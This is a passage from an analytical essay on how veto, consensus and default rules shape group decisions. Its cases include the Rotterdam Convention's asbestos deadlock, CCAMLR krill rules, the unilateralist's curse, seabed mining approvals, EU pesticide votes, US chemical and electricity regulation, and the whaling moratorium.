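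In the model, if each half had to pay 0.4 instead, the programme would be worse for both, but its chance of approval would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The north would withdraw sooner, so the south couldn't hold out as long.

Ginzburg's usual remedy is a deadline after which the committee can no longer approve the project. If today were the last chance, the south would agree, because 0.2 is better than nothing. He finds an exception when the project is costly and the faction whose good news tends to come sooner is small.

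Strulovici's voters have the opposite problem, because they stop too early, but they learn by running the risky project, while Ginzburg's learn by waiting. Ginzburg's committee is also uncertain only about who will gain. If waiting could reveal that a gene drive is dangerous to everyone, hurrying the vote would deprive the board of the evidence it most needs. If missing the deadline means refusal, the mosquitoes at least aren't released, but the deadline will put little pressure on members who expect the applicants to reapply next year.

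### Asbestos

A veto preserves whatever happens when the group fails to agree, which may be the more dangerous outcome. For example, the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires consensus to list a chemical, so one member can block a listing. Once a chemical is listed, each country can say whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must respect the answer, but the chemical isn't banned.

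Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind of asbestos still in wide commercial use. All kinds cause cancer, and the World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. The convention already lists the other five kinds, and its scientific committee found that chrysotile also met the criteria. Members first considered a proposal to list chrysotile in 2006. The proposal has failed at every conference since, including the one in 2025. The next conference is due in 2027, and by then the default of leaving chrysotile unlisted will have lasted more than twenty years.

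Canada, then a leading exporter, was among the early objectors. It dropped its opposition in 2012 and later banned asbestos at home, but the deadlock continued because Russia, Kazakhstan and others still objected. A single remaining objector can keep a proposal off the list, however many other governments change their minds.

When any one member can block a decision, a larger group is more likely to be blocked. If each of 165 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a listing, the chance of at least one objection would be 81%. In practice, objections aren't random, because the governments that mine a mineral are the most likely to oppose listing it.

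Objectors argue that people can use chrysotile safely under proper controls. Even if that were true, it would be a weak argument against listing, because an importing country that agreed with the objectors could still consent to the trade. The veto denies a warning and a right of refusal to countries that might want them.

Members might be able to get around a blocked listing by amending the convention. Listing a chemical always requires consensus, but members can amend the treaty's text by a three-quarters vote if they have exhausted every effort at consensus. In 2017 a group of African countries proposed an amendment to allow three-quarters votes on listings as well, but members didn't adopt it. Such an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the exporters whose consent matters most could decline to ratify it.

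### Krill

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, and its 27 members also decide by consensus. They have a duty to be precautionary. The Maritime Executive's *China and Russia threaten a fundamental principle of the Antarctic Treaty* explains that this means setting low or even zero catch limits while the effects of fishing are uncertain. Between 2024 and 2026, the consensus rule kept one safeguard for krill in place but caused another to end.

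Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals eat. In 1991 the commission set a yearly catch limit of 1.5 million tonnes for the main fishing area, in the south-west Atlantic. Members already recognised the danger of taking too much from one place, and agreed that a catch above 620,000 tonnes would require limits for smaller areas (CCAMLR, 2025). Since 2000 the catch has been capped at that figure. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) calls the cap a trigger level and keeps it in force until members agree how to divide the 1.5 million tonnes among smaller areas.

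A companion rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, divided the 620,000 tonnes among subareas, with no more than a quarter coming from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. The rule had an expiry date, and it lapsed after China and Russia blocked its renewal at the October 2024 meeting, according to Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024).

The fleet could then take the whole catch wherever krill were thickest. In 2025 it reached the ceiling for the first time, and the fishery closed early, in August. *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) attributes the early closure to a growing fleet and to concentrated fishing around the peninsula and the South Orkney Islands, where wildlife also feeds. The industry points out that it takes only about 1% of the region's krill. Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher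 at Stanford, told De Augustinis that this regional average hides the damage, because the boats fish two small spots in an area the size of Europe.

At the October 2025 meeting, the European Union and other members proposed a replacement for the lapsed rule, and Norway proposed raising the catch limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes. Neither proposal reached consensus, as Mongabay reported in *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). The vetoes therefore blocked both a return to stricter rules on where boats could fish and a near doubling of the catch limit.

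The krill fishery reached its catch limit again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season's end, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). Two weeks of talks in Hobart ended on 30 October without agreement on krill rules or new protected areas, the tenth year in a row without a new reserve (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The commission promised a network of reserves in 2009 and has created two (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

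Members have also used the veto to bargain. Chile and Argentina proposed a reserve around the peninsula in 2017, and China and Russia have blocked it ever since. Matts Johansen, who runs the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, told De Augustinis that China renewed its veto in 2025 after other countries refused the higher krill quota. Johansen has an interest in the quota, so this is one side's account, but it fits the laboratory finding that a veto helps its holder bargain. Such bargaining leaves both conservation and fishing rules dependent on a single package. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement from the campaign group Antarctica2030, reports that members have agreed to meet again before the 2027 session to work on the reserve and the krill rules together.

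The ceiling survived these deadlocks because it remains in force until members agree to replace it, while the rule on where to fish had an end date and lapsed. If members had written that rule to continue until they agreed on a successor, the Chinese and Russian vetoes could not have ended it. Unlike a gene drive release, the lapse can be reversed, because the commission can still restore the rule. But a penguin colony that starves in the meantime may not recover.

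Consensus still has a serious defence. Bouton and colleagues point out that many international organisations couldn't exist without some kind of veto, because states won't hand over control of matters they consider their own. Under majority rule, CCAMLR's members could vote for strict krill limits, but if the main fishing nations then left, the limits would cover few of the boats.

### When any member can act alone

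Some groups have no common rule. Suppose each of the eight board members owns a colony of the mosquitoes and can release it without asking anyone. All eight want what is best for the region, but release would leave it worse off by 1. Each member estimates the value of release with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A member favours release if their estimate is above zero.

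For any one member, that requires an error of more than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of the eight makes such an error is

1 − 0.841^8 ≈ 75%

Seven sensible members can't prevent the release, because the member who most overestimates the case for it can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. It shows that when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects the others, and each relies on their own judgment, the step happens more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

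Majority voting nearly removes the problem, because at least five of the eight members must badly overestimate the step's value before a majority favours it, and the chance of that is under 1%. The same calculation for a release that would be worth +1 shows the drawback of a veto.

| Who can release the mosquitoes | Chance of release if it is worth −1 | Chance of release if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
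| Any one member | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Any five members | 0.4% | 97% |
| Only all eight together | Almost 0% | 25% |

If a release requires unanimity, the most pessimistic member blocks a good one 75% of the time, which is as often as the most optimistic member carries out a bad one when anyone can act alone. These figures assume that everyone votes according to their own estimate, which the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model would not always do.

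The board also ties 4–4 on about 2% of harmful releases. If members took a tie to mean that each could act alone, the chance that a harmful release goes ahead would rise from 0.4% to 2.6%, so even a group that votes needs a default that binds its members after a tie.

The size of the curse depends on how hard the step is to judge. If release were worth −3, with the same spread of errors, the chance that anyone favoured it would be only about 1%. But judgments about a new technology may be much less precise. If the errors were three times as large, the chance would return to 75%. Without a vote, independent evidence also increases the risk, because it creates more chances for somebody to be badly wrong. If all eight members relied on the same forecast and so made the same error, the chance of release would be 16%, the same as for a single member.

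In 1997, New Zealand had a case much like the mosquito board's. Officials refused an application to import a virus that kills rabbits, which were ruining farmland. Some farmers smuggled it in anyway, and within about two months of the refusal it was spreading on the South Island. The government couldn't undo the release. The farmers had more to gain than most of the country, so misjudgment may not have been their only reason for acting.

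### How a lone actor could hold back

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should consider the others' views and be more willing to go along with them. The EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, lists three ways to apply this principle in its entry on the unilateralist's curse. A group can adopt a decision procedure, its members can talk before acting, or they can follow a norm of deferring to the others.

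The obvious first step is for members to compare estimates, since this will usually show them who the outlier is. But sharing information can be dangerous if the information itself is the hazard, as with a method for making a weapon, and sometimes the people who could act don't know who else could.

A member who can't consult the others can still reason about them, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do. If seven equally capable people could have released the mosquitoes and none has, they probably saw a reason not to. This kind of inference shows why *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason.

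Suppose that release is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. If everyone acts on any estimate above zero, a harmful release goes ahead 75% of the time. If everyone waits for an estimate above 1.4, a harmful release goes ahead about 6% of the time, and a good one still goes ahead about 97% of the time. The higher threshold is a large improvement for members who never speak to each other, though majority voting still prevents more harmful releases. It also requires all eight members to use it. A member who still acts on any estimate above zero has a 16% chance of carrying out a harmful release alone, and the member most confident in their own judgment is probably the least likely to adopt the higher threshold.

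### When the lone actor is right

Conformity can also stop people from doing good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually turned out well, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Reformers, dissidents and whistle-blowers have often acted against what most people around them thought best.

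The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero. Suppose instead that release is worth +1, but attachment to the status quo makes every member underestimate it by 1.5. A majority then favours release only about 6% of the time, but at least one member favours it 95% of the time. When a whole group shares a bias, a principle of conformity preserves the resulting mistake, and a member acting alone may be the only way to correct it.

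History is a biased guide, though. People remember the dissidents who were right, and nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Many celebrated acts of defiance also left society able to respond. Readers can reject a leaked document and a legislature can repeal a reform, but society can't respond to the release of a gene drive in the same way.

A lone member who suspects that the board is biased can, for example, publish the evidence, ask outsiders to review it or run a caged trial. These options let one person challenge the group without taking the irreversible step for everyone. The objection therefore supports protecting dissent much more strongly than it supports letting a dissenter release the mosquitoes.

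### Mining the seabed without the other countries

A country that acts outside an international body can override that body's default. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters. It has around 170 members, and at least 40 governments support a ban or pause on this mining. The United States never joined the convention, but since 1980 it has had its own law for licensing American companies to mine the same seabed.

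In April 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up those licences. Within days, the US subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese lie on the seabed. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and the subsidiary filed a combined application that month.

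The lumps grow by only a few millimetres in a million years, and some animals live only on them, so mining a site is irreversible on a human timescale. Disagreement among the Authority's members over mining rules tends to hold mining back, although the Authority's approval rule can favour applicants, and the US can issue permits without the members' agreement.

This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the most willing government can decide for the rest. But Bostrom and colleagues' model explains only part of it, since the actors in the model all want the common good and differ only in their estimates. The stated aims of the American order are to secure minerals and compete with China. The United States would gain much of the benefit, while the damage would fall on a seabed that the convention declares the common heritage of mankind. A government in that position could estimate the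 damage correctly and still go ahead.

Remedies such as sharing evidence and deferring to others correct mistakes but do little about conflicting interests. Other governments have more leverage over the ships, processing plants and customers that a mining company needs, many of which are in countries that belong to the convention. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to look into whether companies holding the Authority's exploration contracts were complying with them. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold two of these contracts.

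Supporters of the American approach can reply that the Authority has had since 1994 to agree on rules for mining. They can also rightly say that a body in which so many governments can delay decisions will refuse good projects as well as bad ones, as the 25% in the table shows. But too much caution by the Authority is easier to correct here than an American mistake about the damage, because the minerals will still be there when the Authority's members change their minds, and no later vote can restore mined sites.

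## When has deadlock let a project go ahead?

The International Seabed Authority has not yet approved a mine, but one of its rules could turn a deadlock among its members into approval. Regulators in Europe and the United States have worked under similar rules, and their deadlocks and delays have already allowed new chemicals and let pesticide decisions and electricity prices take effect.

### A mining plan that two countries can save

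A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a government to sponsor its plan. The plan goes first to the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 members and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. It then goes to the Authority's Council, which consists of 36 governments.

Under the 1994 Implementing Agreement, which revised the seabed rules to win over industrial countries, the Council "shall approve" a plan that has received a favourable recommendation unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, or a longer period it has set, the plan counts as approved.

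The chambers are groups of governments with similar interests. Three of them have only four members each: the large consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters from mines on land. If all four members vote, rejecting a plan takes three of them, so a 2–2 tie in one chamber prevents rejection. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), a US non-profit, pointed this out in a briefing note to the Council. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) put the number of votes needed to prevent rejection at three, but two out of four are enough to deny the other side a majority. In principle, two governments could prevent a mining plan from being rejected even if the other 34 on the Council voted against it.

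The result of an even split depends on the commission's recommendation. If the commission advises against the plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can approve it only under its usual rule for important decisions, which requires two thirds in favour and no chamber with a majority opposed. An 18–18 vote then stops the mine. If the commission has recommended approval, the same vote lets the mine go ahead. A bare majority of the commission, 21 members if everyone votes, therefore sets the Council's default.

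Suppose the mosquito board adopted a rule like this, under which a technical panel's favourable report stood unless six of the eight members voted against it. If each member is right 70% of the time, the board would let through about 45% of the dangerous drives that reached it, compared with 6% if release needed five votes. It would wrongly refuse about 1% of safe drives instead of 19%. With the board's usual stakes, the reversed rule does better than the five-vote rule only if the panel's report has already raised the odds of safety above about 43 to 1. If the odds start at 9 to 1, the panel would have to be nearly five times as likely to recommend a safe drive as a dangerous one. A good panel could do that if it had clear tests to apply.

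The seabed rule's negotiators assumed that such tests would exist. According to a 1992 note from the negotiations, quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts, the procedure should ensure that "access would not be denied" to applicants whom the commission found qualified under the Authority's regulations. Oxman traces the rule to American complaints that the original convention gave qualified miners no assurance of a contract. The Council was to write the regulations and the commission was to check each plan against them, so that a few hostile governments could not refuse a company that had passed.

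The International Seabed Authority has regulations for exploration, and the procedure has worked smoothly there. The Authority reports that at one session its Council approved all seven exploration plans before it on the commission's recommendation. It still has no regulations for mining. If the commission had to judge a proposed mine without them, it would have to make up its own criteria, and its recommendation would bind the Council unless a large majority objected.

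### Nauru's two-year deadline

A separate rule applies when the Council hasn't finished the mining regulations. A government whose company intends to apply for a mine can ask the Council to complete them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and a mining plan is awaiting approval, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the convention's general principles and any regulations the Council has provisionally adopted. Blanchard (2021), in *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*, describes this as a safeguard that the United States and other developed countries wanted in case a few governments on the Council held up the regulations.

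Nauru, a small Pacific island state, became the first country to use the rule. In a June 2021 letter, published by the International Seabed Authority (2021), it gave notice that Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which belongs to The Metals Company, intended to apply. Nauru argued that the technology was nearly ready and that investors needed certainty. The Council's African members replied that two years was unlikely to be enough for governments to agree on how to share the proceeds, as the convention requires.

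The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any regulations. By then, governments had spent months arguing over what "consider and provisionally approve" meant. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators’ Briefing Note to the Council on the informal intersessional dialogue* (2023) records broad agreement that approval would not be automatic and that the Council could refuse a plan after considering it. Some governments thought the Council could also postpone a decision until it had regulations, but one delegation called postponement "clearly ultra vires", meaning outside the Council's legal powers.

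The Council's power to refuse may be of little use if the commission recommends approval, because the Council would then need a two-thirds majority and a majority in every chamber to refuse. Germany and the Netherlands proposed that the Council tell the commission to report on any early application without recommending approval. That would restore the usual rule, so a deadlock would stop the mine. China and Norway objected that this would undermine the commission's independence. Pew Charitable Trusts answered that the convention makes the commission subordinate to the Council.

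The Council did not settle the argument. Its July 2023 decision (International Seabed Authority, 2023) repeats that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without regulations. But if a company applies before there are regulations, the decision commits the Council only to discussing the matter at its next meeting, before the commission finishes its review. No company had applied by the end of the July session, according to the International Seabed Authority's *ISA Council closes Part II of its 28th session* (2023).

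Three years later, the regulations, known as the mining code, are still a draft. The Council worked on them again from 13 to 24 July 2026 and will resume in March 2027. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation group, said the code would not be adopted in 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Governments still disagree about how to share the proceeds, whether detailed technical standards must be ready at the same time as the code, and whether the code covers only the metal-rich lumps on the seabed or other deposits too. By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports. In November, France, Tuvalu and Panama were among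 the countries pressing for a ban before the COP31 climate summit, according to MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026).

Oxman notes that the Council must adopt regulations by consensus, so any member can hold up the code. But holding it up doesn't reliably prevent mining, because the two-year deadline has expired and a company could apply to mine without a code. A government that blocks a weak code in the hope of a stronger one could therefore see mining go ahead without any code.

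Deadlock has not yet led to the approval of a mine. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) confirms that the Authority has authorised only exploration. But in July the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, which keeps open a route to a mining application. US regulators should decide by mid-December on an application from NORI's sister company for much of the same seabed, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If deadlock led to the approval of a mine, Nauru and the company would receive much of the benefit. The damage would fall on the shared seabed, and countries that mine the same metals on land could lose income.

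### The European Commission's casting vote

The European Union's default often favours whoever wrote the proposal, whether the proposal permits something or restricts it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts many detailed decisions under existing laws, including which pesticides farmers may use. A committee of national officials then votes on the draft. Approving or rejecting it takes a *qualified majority*, currently 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention doesn't count towards a majority for either side.

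Regulation 182/2011 sets out what happens when EU governments reach no qualified majority for or against a European Commission draft. On matters of human, animal or plant health, the Commission can't adopt the draft after a first inconclusive vote, but it can take it to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote again. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission "may adopt" the draft. Governments can be sure of stopping it only if at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU population, vote against it.

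Deadlocks under this system and the one before it have had quite different results.

| Commission proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict three neonicotinoid insecticides (April 2013) | 15 | 8 | 4 | Restrictions adopted |
| Allow farmers to grow a modified maize, 1507 (February 2014) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No approval issued |
| Renew the weedkiller glyphosate (November 2023) | 17 | 3 | 7 | Renewed for ten years |

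In 2013 the European Commission proposed to protect bees by stopping most uses of three neonicotinoid insecticides on crops that attract bees. When the appeal committee deadlocked, the Commission adopted the restrictions. Farmers risked losing more of their crops to insects, and the manufacturers lost sales. If the restrictions had proved unnecessary, the Commission could have lifted them, and both groups could have recovered.

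Bayer and Syngenta sued, but the EU's General Court upheld the restrictions in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021. By then the governments had reached a majority, voting 16 to 4 in April 2018 to ban all outdoor use. The default gave the bees some protection during the five years it took governments to agree.

In 2023 the same procedure favoured the pesticide glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. But the EU's food safety agency found no critical concern in its 2023 review, though it listed gaps in the data. Seventeen governments voted for renewal, which was enough by number, but they represented too little of the EU's population, about 42%, because Germany, France and Italy abstained. Germany abstained because the parties in its coalition couldn't agree, and its abstention helped to deadlock the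 EU vote.

Glyphosate's EU approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023. If the Commission had done nothing, the pesticide would have come off the EU market, so the expiry date favoured caution even though the voting procedure favoured the Commission's draft. The Commission said it had to decide before then, and renewed the approval with some new conditions. Farm workers, people living near treated fields and wildlife bear the risk if the food safety agency is wrong. Governments can still restrict individual products in their own countries, and environmental groups have challenged the renewal in the General Court.

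The word "may" gives the Commission discretion, which it has used differently for importing genetically modified crops and for growing them. For years, governments have failed to reach a qualified majority on almost every application to import modified food and animal feed, and the Commission has approved dozens of them anyway. It has been much more reluctant to let farmers grow the crops. In 2001, the American seed company Pioneer applied to sell maize 1507 for cultivation. In 2013, the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The Commission then sent it to national ministers, and 19 opposed it, too few to reject it under the weighted votes used at the time.

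The older rules required the Commission to adopt its proposal after such a deadlock, but they set no deadline, and the Commission never adopted it. Governments deadlocked again in 2017 under the present rules, and the Commission again issued no approval. When the body that drafts a proposal can choose whether to adopt it after a deadlock, that body decides whether the project goes ahead.

But the Commission can't skip the vote. In 2010 it approved a genetically modified potato, Amflora, after governments deadlocked. The General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had obtained new scientific advice and changed its draft without sending the new version back to the governments. The governments might well have deadlocked again, but the court held that they were entitled to the chance to decide.

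In 2015 the EU began letting each member country ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on its own territory, and 19 of the 28 did so in all or part of theirs. Goodin and List suggest this solution for federations. It suits maize better than mosquitoes because maize is less likely to spread across borders, since farmers buy new seed and wild relatives of maize don't grow widely in Europe.

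The Commission disliked its role. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, complained in 2016 that governments left it to decide on glyphosate when they couldn't, and said "that is not democracy". In 2017 the Commission proposed to publish how each government voted in the appeal committee and to ignore abstentions when counting, but the proposal stalled. If abstentions had been ignored in 2023, glyphosate would still have been renewed, but the governments would have approved it themselves instead of leaving the decision to the Commission. Of the 20 governments that took a side that year, 17 voted for renewal, and they represented about 93% of those 20 countries' population.

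### Ninety days for a new chemical

A regulator that never votes can also let a project go ahead by running out of time. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If it took no action before the review period ended, the company could start production.

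To stop or limit a chemical, the EPA had to justify doing so, for example by finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk and that there was too little information to judge. But the law didn't require companies to test a chemical before notifying the agency. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA therefore often had to predict a chemical's effects from the behaviour of similar molecules, and it had little evidence for restricting a chemical whose maker had done no tests.

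The EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks from about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed by 2005, and companies often agreed to pause the review period while it negotiated conditions. For the rest, buyers learned very little from the end of the review, which could mean either that the EPA had looked carefully and found nothing wrong or that it had lacked the data to find anything. Workers and customers bore the risk in either case, as did anyone who drank the water if the chemical escaped.

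The votes of a tied board offer some evidence about safety, but an expired deadline leaves the odds of safety roughly where they started. The default is then only as good as the initial estimate of those odds. Most new chemicals may well be harmless enough that allowing immediate sale is the better bet. But the exceptions can include substances that persist for decades, and withdrawing one from sale doesn't remove it from rivers or people's blood.

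Congress reversed the default in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. The EPA must now reach a conclusion about every new chemical before a company can begin production. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds a risk or too little information, it must impose restrictions or require tests first. The review period is still 90 days, with a possible extension, but if the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and finish the review while the chemical stays off the market.

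The 2016 law shifted the burden of delay from the public to the applicants. A backlog built up soon after it took effect, and the EPA missed its deadline for most new chemicals for several years. Manufacturers complained that they were losing customers and that some products would launch abroad instead. Some of the delayed chemicals were probably safer than the ones they would have replaced, so the cautious default probably prolonged exposure to the older products. This experience suggests that reversing a default without also paying for more reviewers can cause long delays.

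### Two against two on electricity prices

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) normally has five members, but one seat was empty in the autumn of 2021. The Federal Power Act lets an electricity company or grid operator file new prices and market rules, which take effect after 60 days unless FERC intervenes. FERC needs a majority to block them, so they take effect if the vote splits 2–2.

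That happened twice within two weeks. In the first filing, PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, asked to relax a rule that set a minimum price for bids from power plants with state subsidies, including many wind, solar and nuclear plants. Richard Glick and Allison Clements supported the change, and James Danly and Mark Christie opposed it. The change took effect on 29 September.

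The second filing came from a group of utilities that wanted to create a new trading platform in the Southeast. This time Danly and Christie supported it, while Glick and Clements worried that the design would give the established utilities an advantage over their competitors. The filing took effect on 12 October. The commissioners had split into the same two pairs both times, and each pair lost once. As in Brussels, the default favoured whoever had filed the text, whatever their politics.

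Customers and rival generators bore the risk of a bad rule, and the sums could be large. In 2014, an earlier 2–2 split at FERC let the results of a New England auction for future generating capacity stand, at a cost of about $3 billion, roughly three times that of the previous auction. When the campaign group Public Citizen challenged this in court, the judges ruled in 2016 that they had nothing to review because FERC had not acted. Customers had to pay the higher prices without any official explanation of why they were lawful.

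Congress closed that gap in 2018. A filing still takes effect when the commissioners are evenly divided, but the law now treats the deadlock as an order that opponents can challenge in court, and each commissioner must explain their view in writing. Both of the 2021 deadlocks reached the courts. In July 2023, a federal appeals court sent the southeastern case back to FERC after finding that the agency had wrongly dismissed the opponents' requests for a rehearing as late. Another appeals court upheld PJM's rule that December.

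FERC can also reopen a price or market rule later, after a complaint or on its own initiative. Customers may not get back everything they have overpaid, but the commission can stop further overpayment once it has a majority. The default therefore gives a proposer only a temporary advantage in most cases, which is much easier to defend than a permanent one.

### The case against silence

Each of these defaults addresses a reasonable worry that opponents without the votes or evidence for a refusal can block a project by delaying the decision. A regulator that refuses an application usually has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge, but a regulator that never decides may leave nothing to challenge. Pioneer waited twelve years before a court told the Commission to move its maize application forward. The World Trade Organization had already ruled in 2006 that earlier European delays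 over modified crops were unjustified.

Delay can also reduce the evidence that the group is waiting for. In July 2026, the chair of the seabed commission told the Council that many exploration companies were spending much less than planned and blaming the missing mining code, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The companies have an interest in saying so, but they also collect much of the data about life on the seabed, so a stalled code may slow the research that supporters of a pause want to see first.

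A deadline with automatic approval deals with this by giving officials a reason to work quickly and opponents a reason to state their case. It works best where most applications are sound, the regulator has enough staff and a later majority can correct a mistake. These conditions broadly hold for electricity prices. The rule is poorly suited to a persistent chemical, and even less suited to a gene drive. If the mosquito board's reviewers fell behind, the insects would be released by default, and most of the consequences would fall on other people.

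Regulators can also be put under pressure to decide without the applicant getting what it asked for. The EPA has to refund the applicant's fee if it doesn't decide in time, though its record suggests that a refund is too small a penalty. The General Court ruled against the Commission for failing to act on maize, but did not approve the crop. FERC's commissioners must publish their reasons when they deadlock, which would be just as useful to an applicant if a 2–2 vote counted as a refusal.

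## When has deadlock held a project back?

Deadlock has also helped to stop some projects for decades, including commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica, a nuclear waste repository in Nevada and new genetically modified crops in Europe. But stopping a project isn't always the cautious outcome, because something that continues in the meantime may be more dangerous, and people who want the project may find a way around the rule that stops it.

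### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets hunting limits in a document called the Schedule. Members need three quarters of the votes to amend the Schedule but only a simple majority to pass a resolution, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Resolutions aren't binding, and abstentions don't count in either kind of vote. In 1982 members amended the Schedule to set every commercial catch limit at zero, and the ban took effect in 1986.

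| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | 25 | 7 | Three quarters | Passed |
| 2006 | Declare the ban "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | Half | Passed, without legal effect |
| 2018 | Allow commercial whaling again | 27 | 41 | Three quarters | Failed |
| 2024 | Support the ban | 37 | 12 | Half | Passed |
| 2024 | Create a South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 40 | 14 | Three quarters | Failed |

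The whaling ban survived even when its supporters lost a vote. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, which carries a statement from anti-whaling campaigners, calls the 33–32 result in 2006 a historic change. Yet the catch limits stayed at zero, because raising them would have taken 49 of the 65 votes. Members then spent nearly three years negotiating a compromise that would have allowed some commercial hunting under the IWC's control. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that the talks collapsed in Morocco in 2010 and the ban continued.

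Supporters of the ban have since become much stronger. The European Union proposed the 2024 resolution, and Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. A resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling didn't reach a vote at the October 2026 meeting in Hobart, as Alberts reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). If all 89 members voted, lifting the ban would take 67 votes, so any 23 members could keep it in place.

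The three-quarters rule favours whatever is already in the Schedule, which hasn't always been good for whales. A United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to whaling in 1972, but proposals for a general ban failed in the IWC for the next decade, at least once with a majority in favour. The same rule now blocks the South Atlantic sanctuary. World Animal News' *Denied Protection Again* reports that the 2024 vote was 40 to 14 with three abstentions, which is 74% in favour. If one opponent had abstained, the sanctuary would have passed. It failed again in Hobart, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026).

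Whalers now kill far fewer whales than in the 1960s, when Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the catch at nearly 70,000 a year. Jennifer D. (2026), in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*, puts the total since 1986 at more than 45,000, or roughly 1,100 a year. The ban isn't the only reason for the decline, because catches had already fallen a long way by 1982 as the larger species ran out and the IWC cut its quotas.

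Most of the whales killed commercially since then died because whaling countries found ways round the ban:

- *Objecting.* A member that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days isn't bound by it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Norway resumed commercial hunting under its objection in 1993.
- *Research permits.* Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, then issued its whalers with scientific permits. eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* notes that they killed hundreds of whales in the Antarctic and elsewhere. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify as scientific research.
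- *Leaving.* Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial hunting in its own waters.

When Japan left the IWC, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, which benefited whales. But the IWC lost what influence it had over Japan's catch.

The deadlock was plainly cautious for species that whalers had nearly wiped out, because extinction is permanent and a country that stops whaling can resume later. The case is weaker for minke whales, which are smaller and much more common. The 1982 decision promised a review by 1990, and the IWC's scientists produced a deliberately cautious formula for setting quotas. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the IWC wouldn't adopt it. Members accepted the formula in principle the next year but have never used it.

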